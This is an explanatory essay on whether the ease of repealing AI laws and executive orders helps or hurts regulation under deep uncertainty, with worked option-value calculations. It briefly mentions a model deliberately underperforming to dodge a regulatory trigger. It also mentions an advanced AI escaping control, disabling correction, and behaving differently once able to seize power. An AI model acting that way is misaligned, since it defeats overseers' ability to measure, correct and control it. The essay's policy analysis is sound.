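# Reversibility as a virtue of AI regulation under deep uncertainty

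## Why the ease of repealing AI policy is disputed

AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, agency rules and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it is recent, and governments have already reversed some of it. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A policy's reversibility is how easily it can be repealed or amended, and how far its effects can be undone. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether reversibility is a weakness. Some see it as a reason to prefer technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable. Others argue that the ability to withdraw rules is valuable because rules for a poorly understood technology will often be wrong.

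### The objection

The strongest form of the objection is that if the most dangerous systems are still some elections away, AI laws look like a poor bet compared with technical research. A campaign for a law takes years and uses up political goodwill. Even if it succeeds, the law or order lasts only while the people in power tolerate it, so it would have to survive every election until those systems arrive. A technical result, such as a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, does not need a political majority. Researchers need to find it only once, and after they publish it, any developer can use it under any government and later researchers can build on it.

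Few writers argue at length that AI policy is easy to repeal, and most mention it only in passing in pieces about something else. After the 2024 election, Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* described the United States as "starting over on AI policy at the federal level". *Have we already lost*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, lists reasons for pessimism about AI safety, including that many promising developments in American AI governance "were explicitly opposed and or revoked by the current US Administration". *Federal AI regulation four year cycle*, an undated essay on a personal site, makes the claim most bluntly, stating that without comprehensive legislation, federal AI rules switch on and off with the presidency. That condition limits the claim to executive orders and the rules that depend on them.

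Governments can also lose interest in AI safety while the law stays the same. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts the UK's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, which was renamed the "AI Action Summit" and where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

The other half of the objection, that technical results last, deserves more scrutiny than it gets. The same LessWrong post that complains of revoked policies also reviews the ambitious technical research programmes of 2024 and concludes that "none of these agendas has really paid off in a massive way". Technical research can outlast a policy only if it produces results, and those results may still go unused. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that political will helps provide the time needed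 to apply technical safety work at all.

*(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) makes a fuller case for technical work, arguing that policy careers are worthwhile only if technical researchers eventually solve the underlying problems. In May 2023, tlevin withdrew the conclusion and recommended governance work to most readers, because policy had come to look more tractable than expected and alignment research less so. Neither judgement was based on durability.

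### The reply

The reply is that lawmakers don't know which rule is right. Even a popular, well-meant law can fail when the problem changes. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the opioid crisis. Congress passed major legislation in 2016 and 2018, mostly aimed at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally produced fentanyl had replaced prescription drugs as the cause. AI changes faster than the drug trade. A legislature that regulates it now will probably get something wrong, and a mistake does more damage the longer it stays in force. Some rules will also suffer regulatory capture, meaning that all or part of the regulated industry steers them toward its own interests and against the public's. A bad or captured rule that nobody can remove may be worse than no rule. Lawmakers who are confident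 they can reverse a rule can therefore reasonably act earlier than lawmakers who get only one attempt.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) presents the most developed case for keeping regulatory choices open until more is known. Economists call the value of keeping choices open option value. The paper proposes that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while spending heavily on the capacity to regulate well later: expert staff, information about the most capable ("frontier") models, and legal definitions that officials can update.

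One example in their essay is also awkward for their side. They praise a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden, which they estimate would have required about five companies to send the department one email every few months. AI companies did not object to the basic idea, though some conservatives disputed the legal basis. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it, although no one had shown that the rule did harm. The reply recommends light, informative measures of this kind, but this one was dropped in the way the objection predicts.

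The two sides also disagree about how easily policies can be undone. The objection depends on policies being fragile, but Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", which is why they want few rigid rules at the start. 80,000 Hours reverses the objection's comparison between policy and research, arguing that reversing a harmful policy "is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report". Both views could be accurate if the first describes executive orders and the second describes established regulatory systems.

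### Terms the argument depends on

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model of the problem. Car insurers, by contrast, face measurable risk, because decades of claims let them estimate roughly how many drivers will crash, though not which ones. Advanced AI has no such record. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that a model's overall training performance improves along a fairly regular curve as developers add data and computing power, but which abilities it will gain is hard to predict. One of the paper's examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25 percent of them, up from 2 percent for earlier models.

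This uncertainty makes it hard for regulators to decide when to act. Kolt and colleagues write that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do and the consequences, it may be too late to intervene effectively. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it. By the time they know what to fix, firms have invested, users have formed habits, and changing course has become expensive. In a preview version of the optionality essay, Winter and Bullock apply the dilemma to rules as well. They write that governments that act too early risk "locking in poorly designed rules", while those that act too late may lose the chance to intervene. Revocable rules could let a government act early and correct its mistakes later, but only if it actually makes the corrections.

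The most common barrier to repeal is entrenchment, which covers anything that makes a rule hard to change. Sometimes the cause is legal design, as when a constitution requires a two-thirds vote. Firms that have adapted to the rule, officials who administer it, or simple inattention can also entrench it. Under a sunset clause, the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so inattention ends the rule instead of preserving it.

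Congress can in effect repeal state AI laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A single act could remove the AI laws of California, New York and every other state, and bar the states from passing new ones. 80,000 Hours mentions this as a risk of working on state policy. Bullock (2026), in a short restatement of the case for optionality, lists avoiding "premature and overbroad preemption of state laws" among the measures that keep options open.

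The dispute depends most on whether repeal is selective or indiscriminate. Selective repeal is more likely to remove bad rules than good ones, while indiscriminate repeal, which can follow a change of government, removes both equally often. After Trump's election, *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raised concerns about indiscriminate repeal. The institute, a federal body that tests frontier models, had strong technical staff, no regulatory powers and agreements with the leading labs to test models before release. The essay asked whether the new government should destroy that work because of what Biden's had done to the idea of AI safety. The reply to the objection holds only if repeal is at least somewhat selective. Otherwise, easy revocation shortens the life of good rules as much as bad ones, and the case for it has to rest on bad rules doing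 more damage than good rules prevent.

### Text, effects and harm

When people call an AI policy reversible, they may mean that its legal text, its effects on firms and institutions, or the harm it is supposed to prevent can be reversed. For the same policy, one of these can be much easier to reverse than another.

The text is the simplest. A president can revoke an order in an afternoon.

Revoking the Biden executive order did not immediately undo its effects. According to *Federal AI regulation four year cycle*, firms that had built reporting and evaluation systems for it found they had overspent once it was revoked, though some of the engineering kept its value. In a forum exchange under *Shift resources to advocacy now*, two participants disagreed about the order's legacy. One thought it had made safety evaluations more visible inside the labs, and that having to report bad findings gives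 a company a strong incentive to reduce them. The other thought that acting by executive order alone had made further legislation harder to pass. Neither had measurements, but both were describing effects that would remain after a revocation.

Institutions can also persist. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* noted that the US AI Safety Institute existed only "on a temporary basis" and urged the Trump administration to work with Congress to continue it. Yet in 2026 Winter and Bullock could still describe a US government centre running joint tests of unreleased models with its British counterpart. Such persistence both helps and weakens the case for optionality, since the capacity its advocates want governments to build would also be hard to dismantle. Bullock concedes that a libertarian may see the plan as giving the government a tool and promising that it will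 not imagine problems to use it on.

Repealing a policy can also allow harm that reinstating it would not undo. Kolt and colleagues use the analogy of a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work far better before the disease has spread beyond containment. A government can lift a lockdown one day and reimpose it the next, but it cannot undo the infections that happened in between. For AI, Hyperdimensional gives the hypothetical example of the accidental release of "a dangerous and infinitely replicable thing", which no later policy could retrieve. The objection is strongest in cases like this, where the harm is irreversible and could occur during a single presidential term without the policy.

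Rules can also do irreversible harm. Setting out the case against regulation, Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented if regulatory barriers had not made it more expensive. Repealing those barriers now would not help those people. Being able to repeal a mistaken rule therefore limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, and how much it helps depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake.

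### How easily different legal forms come undone

By the effort needed to undo the text, the main forms run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

| Legal form | Who can undo it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Whoever made it, at any time | Companies' safety policies for frontier models |
| Executive order | The president, by signature | Biden's order of October 2023 |
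| Agency rule | The agency, usually after public notice and comment | The Commerce Department's reporting rule, which never got past the proposal stage |
| Statute | The legislature, by passing another law | California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act |
| Treaty | All parties to change the text; often one party alone to leave, after notice | No treaty restricts frontier AI development |

Companies have already loosened voluntary commitments without any election. *Have we already lost* reports that even Anthropic, which pioneered company policies for halting development when dangerous capabilities appear, has made its own policy substantially less strict. Treaties are less secure than their place in the table suggests, because leaving one can be much easier than amending it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. Winter and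 Bullock see no realistic chance of a treaty banning frontier AI development in the near future, so this has little practical relevance to AI for now.

How a law is drafted can matter as much as its legal form in determining how easy it is to change. A statute may leave some of its contents to an agency, which can then revise them without a new law. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under 6 million dollars. Winter and Bullock use the case to argue that agencies should decide what counts as a frontier model, because they can update a definition quickly. They also note that earlier drafts had left the definition to a regulator, and that the legislature probably added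 the threshold to assure startups that the law would never reach them. That assurance is worth something only if the threshold is hard to change, so a more flexible bill may lose some of the support it needs to pass.

Kolt and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act itself to be difficult to amend, but it lets officials change certain provisions through delegated acts, technical standards and a code of practice. They observe that the main AI frameworks do not specify what information should prompt a change. They think this may be an advantage, since nobody can list every contingency beforehand. But it means officials can revise a rule in response to either new evidence or new political pressure, and the procedure will look the same.

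### The questions of fact

Comparing how long different forms of policy last is an obvious way to test the objection. If statutes routinely outlive changes of government, the objection becomes only a warning against relying on executive orders. Even presidents may reverse less than they announce. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* found "some surprising overlap" between the AI policies of the first Trump administration and Biden's.

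How long rules last cannot settle the dispute alone, because bad rules should be short-lived. The harder question is whether the rules that get repealed tend to be those that failed. Expiry dates might make this more likely by forcing legislators to review each rule, or they might let opponents end a good law by doing nothing. Companies with permanent lobbyists can also take part every time a rule is reopened, which the public mostly cannot do. If so, frequent revision would favour the industry, and the reply's remedy for capture would make capture worse.

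## Arguments for acting, waiting and keeping rules revocable

### When a revocable rule is worth more

The value of being able to repeal a rule depends on how likely the rule is to be good, how much it helps or harms, and which rules later governments actually remove. Suppose a proposed rule is good with probability p, in which case it is worth G, and is otherwise bad, in which case it costs B. If lawmakers entrench the rule, it stays in force whichever it turns out to be, and its expected value is pG − (1 − p)B. If they leave it revocable, it survives with probability kg if it is good and kb if it is bad. Repealing a bad rule saves B, and repealing a good one gives up G. Revocability therefore beats entrenchment when

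(1 − p) × B × (1 − kb) > p × G × (1 − kg).

The left side is the expected harm that repeal prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that it destroys.

If a rule has a 60 percent chance of being good (p = 0.6), and G and B both equal 10, it is worth 6 − 4 = 2 when entrenched. If repeal is selective, so that good rules survive 80 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent, a revocable version is worth 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6. If repeal is indiscriminate, so that good and bad rules each survive half the time, the revocable version is worth 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the entrenched rule.

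When good and bad rules survive equally often, revocability only shrinks a rule's expected value toward zero. A rule worth passing loses some of its value, and lawmakers should never have passed a rule with negative expected value. Revocability raises a rule's expected value only if bad rules lapse sufficiently more often than good ones, and the required ratio rises with lawmakers' confidence in the rule. If a good rule would do as much good as a bad one would do harm, bad rules must lapse more than 1.5 times as often as good ones when lawmakers are 60% confident that the rule is good, and more than nine times as often when they are 90% confident.

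Selective repeal also lets lawmakers act on weaker evidence. With equal stakes, a permanent rule is worth passing only if it is more likely to be good than bad, whereas a revocable rule with the selective survival rates above needs only a probability of being good above about 0.27.

Irreversible harm can overturn this result. Suppose that whenever a good rule lapses, society suffers a permanent loss L on top of the lost benefit. In the selective case, the chance that the rule is good and lapses anyway is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the revocable rule is worth 3.6 − 0.12L. Once L passes about 13.3, the revocable rule is worth less than the entrenched rule's 2, even though repeal mostly removes bad rules. Failing to pass a good rule may cause the same loss. If so, the expected loss from having no rule is 0.6L, five times the expected loss from a lapse.

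| Choice | Expected value with no permanent loss | Expected value with L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched rule | 2 | 2 |
| Revocable rule, selective repeal | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Revocable rule, indiscriminate repeal | 1 | −5 |
| No rule | 0 | −12 |

These numbers are illustrative, and under deep uncertainty nobody knows p or L. Unlike formal models of learning, the calculation also leaves out what governments learn along the way. It still helps locate disagreements, because most positions on when to regulate AI depend on a claim about one or two of these terms.

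### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Because it will have military uses, governments will eventually have to oversee it in some way. Building an institution competent to do so takes years. They leave the defense of the timing assumption to other writers. Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to start building the institution before knowing what rules it will enforce.

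The word "radical" refers to how much they want governments to commit. They argue that even a five percent chance of improving such a transition would justify almost any amount of money, effort and political capital, but they want to avoid slowing innovation.

Most of Winter and Bullock's measures give officials information. Developers would report test results and security practices to an agency and publish material that is less sensitive, and auditors would later check both. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without being fired, even if no one had broken a law. California's SB 53 already protects employees, but only those whose jobs involve catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock also want security standards for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because a government can't control the use of a model that a foreign state has already copied. They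 want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, a basis in statute and more money.

B is small for all of these rules. If a bad version of a reporting rule does 1 unit of harm instead of 10, and the other numbers stay the same, the option to repeal it is worth 0.28, but the risk of losing a good version takes away 1.2. Lawmakers should then make the rule hard to repeal. Asking Congress to write the testing centre into law is consistent with this, even though the essay is about flexibility. In effect, the essay argues for durable information-gathering and for patience about restricting what developers may do.

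The case for patience relies on Winter and Bullock's claim that regulation is sticky, which here means that kb is high. Their example of a mistimed law is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and was made mostly obsolete by the personal computer almost at once. They contrast it with the American government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which they think looks better in hindsight. Two examples can't establish how often bad rules persist. They have better evidence that a decision not to regulate can also become entrenched. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they argue that a broad federal ban on state AI laws, like the moratorium that failed in 2025, would probably never be reversed or followed by federal rules.

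Winter and Bullock propose oversight by elected officials in response to the libertarian worry about premature regulation. They concede that an agency able to change rules quickly may do so with less public input, but they think an unprepared government might do something far less democratic in an emergency, such as taking over AI development. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because they worry that officials might abuse new powers. They cite a dispute in which, by their account, the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Some people would rely on private regulators instead, but Winter and Bullock reply that the leading proposals for this still need a capable government office to license the regulators.

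Regulatory capacity may be less durable than the plan requires. A reader replying to Bullock's restatement of the argument said that a June 2026 Supreme Court decision had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The reader argued that the agency will struggle to build an expert staff if the president can fire commissioners at will. A new president could then weaken both good and bad regulatory capacity without repealing anything.

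Another reader raised the harder problem of deciding when to use the option. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but they don't say what would make it clear. AI will probably still be uncertain next year and the year after, so an opponent of regulation can give "keep options open" as a reason for delay every time the question comes up, and the option is worth nothing if it is never used. Winter and Bullock also warn that if governments start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. The same applies to starting work on the rules, which also take years to pass. One type of flexible rule they recommend, a law that takes effect only when a stated condition is met, would partly solve the problem by committing the government in advance to using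 the option.

### The case for waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, draws a less interventionist conclusion from the same idea. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds what finance theorists call a real option. Building now gives up the chance to see how demand develops, so the factory has to earn enough to cover the value of that chance as well as its own cost. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, and that when technology is moving faster than law, the best response is often to wait until problems appear before making new rules.

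The analogy works best for rules that are hard to undo, so Rinehart's argument is good against entrenched statutes but weaker against revocable rules. A factory is a poor investment under uncertainty because the owner can't recover the money if demand falls. But if a legislature could repeal a rule as easily as it passed it, and the rule did little damage in the meantime, acting today would leave the legislature with much the same choices next year. With p = 0.4 and the earlier stakes, a permanent rule is worth −2 and waiting is better, while a revocable rule under selective repeal is worth 1.4.

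Rinehart also denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned, and counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on it. A longer version of the argument, The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, cites the Justice Department's win over Meta on biased housing advertisements and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It objects to a Texas bill that would have made developers update compliance documents after every substantial change to a model, which could mean almost monthly updates for the largest language models. It favors having states close gaps in existing law, and praises Massachusetts for simply announcing that its consumer protection law covered AI.

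These cases show that existing law can deal with discrimination and unfair treatment, where the victims survive and a court can order a remedy. They provide little evidence about catastrophes. For catastrophic risks, Rinehart holds that rushed state laws are the wrong tool and that detection matters more than prevention. But governments can detect dangerous abilities only if someone tells them what the models can do, which is a reason to adopt the reporting rules that Winter and Bullock propose. Rinehart also admits that waiting burdens businesses, because the flexibility it gives regulators leaves companies uncertain about the law. Some firms lobby for federal laws partly to end that uncertainty.

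Winter and Bullock think that supporters of a hands-off approach usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, is an exception. In an interview with Wiblin, he said he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years and took the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously, but he still held that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Better evidence about AI progress would not settle a disagreement over that view, because the view is about what governments are for.

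Waiting also has consequences that later action may not reverse. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (February 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, makes this argument against critics who say they favour rules on catastrophic risk but oppose each bill that contains them. The bill at issue was New York's RAISE Act. As then drafted, it required developers that spent at least 100 million dollars on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Critics said its terms were vague, the state attorney general lacked the resources to enforce it and its penalties might be set at the wrong level.

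Salib accepts much of this but replies that the same complaints apply to almost any law, since all laws contain some vague words and all regulators have limited budgets. Salib argues that the critics were comparing the bill with an ideal federal statute that Congress showed no sign of passing, when the realistic alternative was no law. If bad state laws multiplied, Congress could still preempt them later. Salib adds that large language models went from "useless curiosities to elite computer programmers" in about four years, so waiting out a presidential term could mean missing the period that matters. Salib is generally sceptical of AI regulation, which gives the argument more weight. New York went on to enact a version of the law.

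The weak point in Salib's argument is the assumption that Congress will preempt bad state rules when needed. Congress passes few laws, and by the time bad state rules have spread, some firms may prefer to keep them. Still, a mild law that lets companies choose their own safeguards imposes a small burden (B), and a critic who rejects it has to explain why having no law would be better.

### Statutes designed to change

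In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) expect badly drafted statutes to persist, partly because the people firms hire to manage compliance gain an interest in keeping them. They compare writing durable, technology-specific AI laws to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". A mistaken rule can also have effects outside its jurisdiction. California's flammability standard for furniture became the de facto national standard and put flame retardants in homes before people understood their harm to health.

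Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, which judges develop case by case. If a chatbot defames someone or a defective autonomous machine causes an injury, courts can apply existing tests of fault and reasonable care, and they learn facts from each lawsuit that no legislature could have foreseen. Judges can revise the law this way regardless of elections. But they mostly do so after somebody has been hurt, and they need a surviving plaintiff and a defendant able to pay. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes.

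They recommend three devices for those statutes. A sunset clause would make supporters prove that a law deserves renewal. A sunrise clause delays the law until the government can enforce it, for example until an agency has staff who can judge a developer's safety tests. A duty of retrospective review requires officials to check later whether the law reduced the harm it targeted, using measures the legislature chose at the start.

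Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, admits that sunset clauses and required reviews often disappoint. Legislators can win over opponents by promising a serious review and then make the law permanent without one. A vague sunset leaves firms unsure whether compliance is worth the investment. Reviews can also become a formality. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time. Frazier infers that legislators, who review their statutes far less often, probably make many mistakes too. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence for this, since it counts clarifications and agencies may have picked rules they already meant to change. The contrast between the two periods is more informative, because it suggests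 that a duty to review achieves only as much as officials want it to.

In terms of the condition, a sunset clause lowers both kg and kb, and helps only if it lowers kb sufficiently more than kg. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislatures will pass adaptive statutes, because voters reward visible action over careful experiment. This doubt also counts against existing sunset clauses, since legislators who lack the patience to write a good review clause are unlikely to judge the evidence carefully at the renewal vote. As a remedy, Frazier proposes that university law centres evaluate the laws independently. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) adds that adaptive policy needs leaders who can admit without embarrassment that something they tried failed.

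Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between acting badly now and acting too late, because it assumes that lawmakers get only one attempt. Early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour but neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. AI regulators may make a similar mistake and should expect to correct it. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that agreement on rules is hard to reach, that institutions favour stability, and that rules are therefore more likely to persist than to be revisited.

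A further difficulty is that Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser defend revision in principle while "putting the politics of AI regulation aside". In their own opening example, the European Commission proposed revising the AI Act before all of it had come into force, and commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. Politics largely determines whether revision removes the rules that failed or the rules that powerful companies and governments dislike, so it can't be put aside in deciding whether revocability is worth having.

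Lawmakers can rely less on later politics by writing revisions into the law from the start. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes statutes that apply different rules depending on what AI does. For example, unemployment benefits would rise if job losses mounted, and other policies would take effect if employment grew. Safety duties could become stricter as models become more capable, with bans on some models or uses past a certain point. Lawmakers would not have to guess how AI will develop, and companies would know in advance which rules each development would bring.

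Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, likes the idea in principle of a law that stays dormant until a trigger is met, but expects it to fail in practice. If the trigger is vague, such as the judgement of an expert panel, companies can't tell when the law will apply. If it is a specific test score, they can game it, for instance by having a model deliberately underperform. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. Leicht concludes that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively yet, but opposes a moratorium because the need for action could arise suddenly. A hostile legislature can also repeal a dormant law before its trigger is met, and few people will defend it because nobody has yet felt its benefits.

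Leicht also has doubts about the light transparency rules that nearly everyone in this debate accepts. These rules make sense whatever form AI takes, but campaigners who call AI the riskiest technology in history and then ask for disclosure give politicians little reason to take up the cause. Rules with small B may have weak political support, which would make them easy to repeal even though there is little reason to repeal them.

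Some supporters of adaptive rules acknowledge that the rules have limits. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) lists insufficient oversight as a risk of its own approach. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. But it proposes separate strategies for extreme risks, such as planning for scenarios before they occur.

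### Harms that leave no second chance

People who favour precaution think L is so large that it outweighs the other terms. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration now applies beyond the environment and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Under Principle 15, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues see uncertainty about the extinction risk as the reason to regulate, and think opponents are wrong to use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

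The legal claim is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. They also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the deeper objection that strict precaution forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because all of them carry some risk. Winter and Bullock apply a version of this objection to AI, arguing that a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so blocking it could also cause a permanent loss. They add that restricting research in democracies might not reduce the danger while authoritarian states continue theirs.

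Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that foreign competition justifies weaker rules. Abiri agrees that AI raises real security problems but argues that they call for stronger regulation, and that governments which drop safeguards for fear of falling behind make the technology more dangerous for themselves as well. This is a good reply to the claim that deregulation makes a country safe, but it doesn't show that one country's restrictions would reduce the total risk if other countries refused to follow.

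The precautionary case for banning superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, relies on the fact that a government can lift a ban later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. A June 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, urges the UK to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban, because the chance to avoid extinction "will not be offered to us a second time". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, supports a prohibition that would last until the risk is very low. This ban is meant to be revocable, so its supporters can fairly say that they are the ones keeping options open. Their opponents see a risk that it would prove as hard to repeal as other regulation and outlast its purpose.

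Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, explains why a plan to correct mistakes later may not help. Engineers could not physically reach the Viking 1 lander on Mars, but they had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to fix how it managed its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact with the lander and could not correct the mistake. An advanced AI that escaped human control could likewise disable the means of correcting it. As Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser rightly note, a legislature can amend a rule many times, but an amendment does not help if an earlier failure has left nobody able to act on it.

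The usual reply is that weaker AI systems will fail first, in ways people survive, and that regulators can learn from those failures. Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will carry over, because a system too weak to seize power has good reason to behave differently from one that could, much as someone who can be trusted with ten dollars may not be trustworthy with a billion. A commenter on the post thought the remaining question was how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones. If much of it does, governments may be able to start with revocable rules and tighten them as smaller failures accumulate. Otherwise, they have to adopt a rule against the worst failures before the evidence for it is complete, and keep it in force through the elections in between.

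## Formal models of choices that cannot be undone

### Option value

Economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting for evidence since the 1970s, at first for decisions such as whether to dam a river or clear a forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis overrates irreversible projects when their benefits are uncertain and better information will arrive later. Claude Henry independently reached the same result that year. The ordinary method replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and compares the totals. This leaves out an advantage of waiting, since people can still clear a forest after learning that it has little value but can't bring it back if they clear it first and learn that it was valuable.

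Arrow and Fisher introduced the term quasi-option value, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate as the value of waiting when information will arrive minus the value of waiting when it won't. A planner who ignored future information would still choose correctly if immediate development were taxed by this amount. The tax is never negative, but if the benefits of early development are large enough to cover the expected later losses, the planner should go ahead even though the step is irreversible. As an OECD chapter on the subject makes clear, the argument requires a real opportunity to learn, because delay gains nothing if the ignorance will last.

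### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, counting all its effects from the day a government allows it, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Allowing it now has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. A permanent ban is worth 0, so a government choosing between these two options should allow it.

Suppose that the government can ban the technology for one period and learn the truth in the meantime. It lifts the ban only if the news is good, so it has a 0.7 probability of gaining 10 one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a gain next period worth 90 percent of the same gain today, the temporary ban is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. That is over six times the value of allowing the technology at once, even though the technology is worth having on average.

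The result depends on how the government learns. If it can learn only from deployment, it knows no more after the ban than before. It then allows the technology for an expected value of 1, worth 0.9 today, so the ban has only delayed the technology by one period. The quasi-option value is the difference between 6.3 and 0.9, or 5.4, which equals the discounted loss that waiting allows the government to avoid (0.9 × 0.3 × 20).

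Opponents of temporary bans often doubt that a government would lift one. If the government lifts the ban with probability q after good news, and never after bad news, the ban is worth 6.3q. This is better than allowing the technology whenever q exceeds about 0.16, so even a government that left an unnecessary ban in place five times out of six would do better by imposing it. With these stakes, the concern that a ban may not be lifted is a weaker objection than the claim that a ban yields no information.

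### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Robert Pindyck, an economist who helped develop the theory of business investment under uncertainty, pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. A policy often forces firms to spend money that they can't recover, which is a reason to wait until the policy is clearly needed. Pollution can also do lasting damage, which is a reason to act before anyone is sure. People who invoke option value for only one side of a dispute about regulation have usually overlooked one of the two.

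A second calculation shows how the two trade off. Suppose that a technology has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, a rule adopted today averts harm worth 20. Complying with the rule requires equipment that costs S and has no resale value. Adopting the rule now is worth 6 − S. If the government instead waits one period to learn the truth, firms buy the equipment only if they need it, but a dangerous technology does lasting damage D in the meantime, on top of the ordinary harm of one more period without the rule. Waiting is then worth

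0.9 × 0.3 × (20 − S) − 0.3D.

Acting now is better when the sunk cost of the equipment, S, is below about 0.8 + 0.4D, where D is the lasting damage. With no lasting damage, even a modest sunk cost makes it better to wait. With D = 10, the government should act now unless the equipment costs more than about 4.9.

Repeal changes the answer only if it can stop the spending. Suppose the total compliance cost is the same, but firms pay it in equal yearly instalments, as they would for staff or routine reporting, and the government repeals the rule if the technology proves safe. Acting now is then better whenever S is below 6 + 3D. With no lasting damage, the highest cost at which early action makes sense rises from about 0.8 to 6. But if the government leaves the rule in force after the technology proves safe, the instalments continue and eventually add up to S, which for this purpose is the same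 as a sunk cost paid at the start.

### When time alone brings news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With some probability, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after which it does harm wherever firms use it, and the harm grows with the technology's capability. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, but others cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

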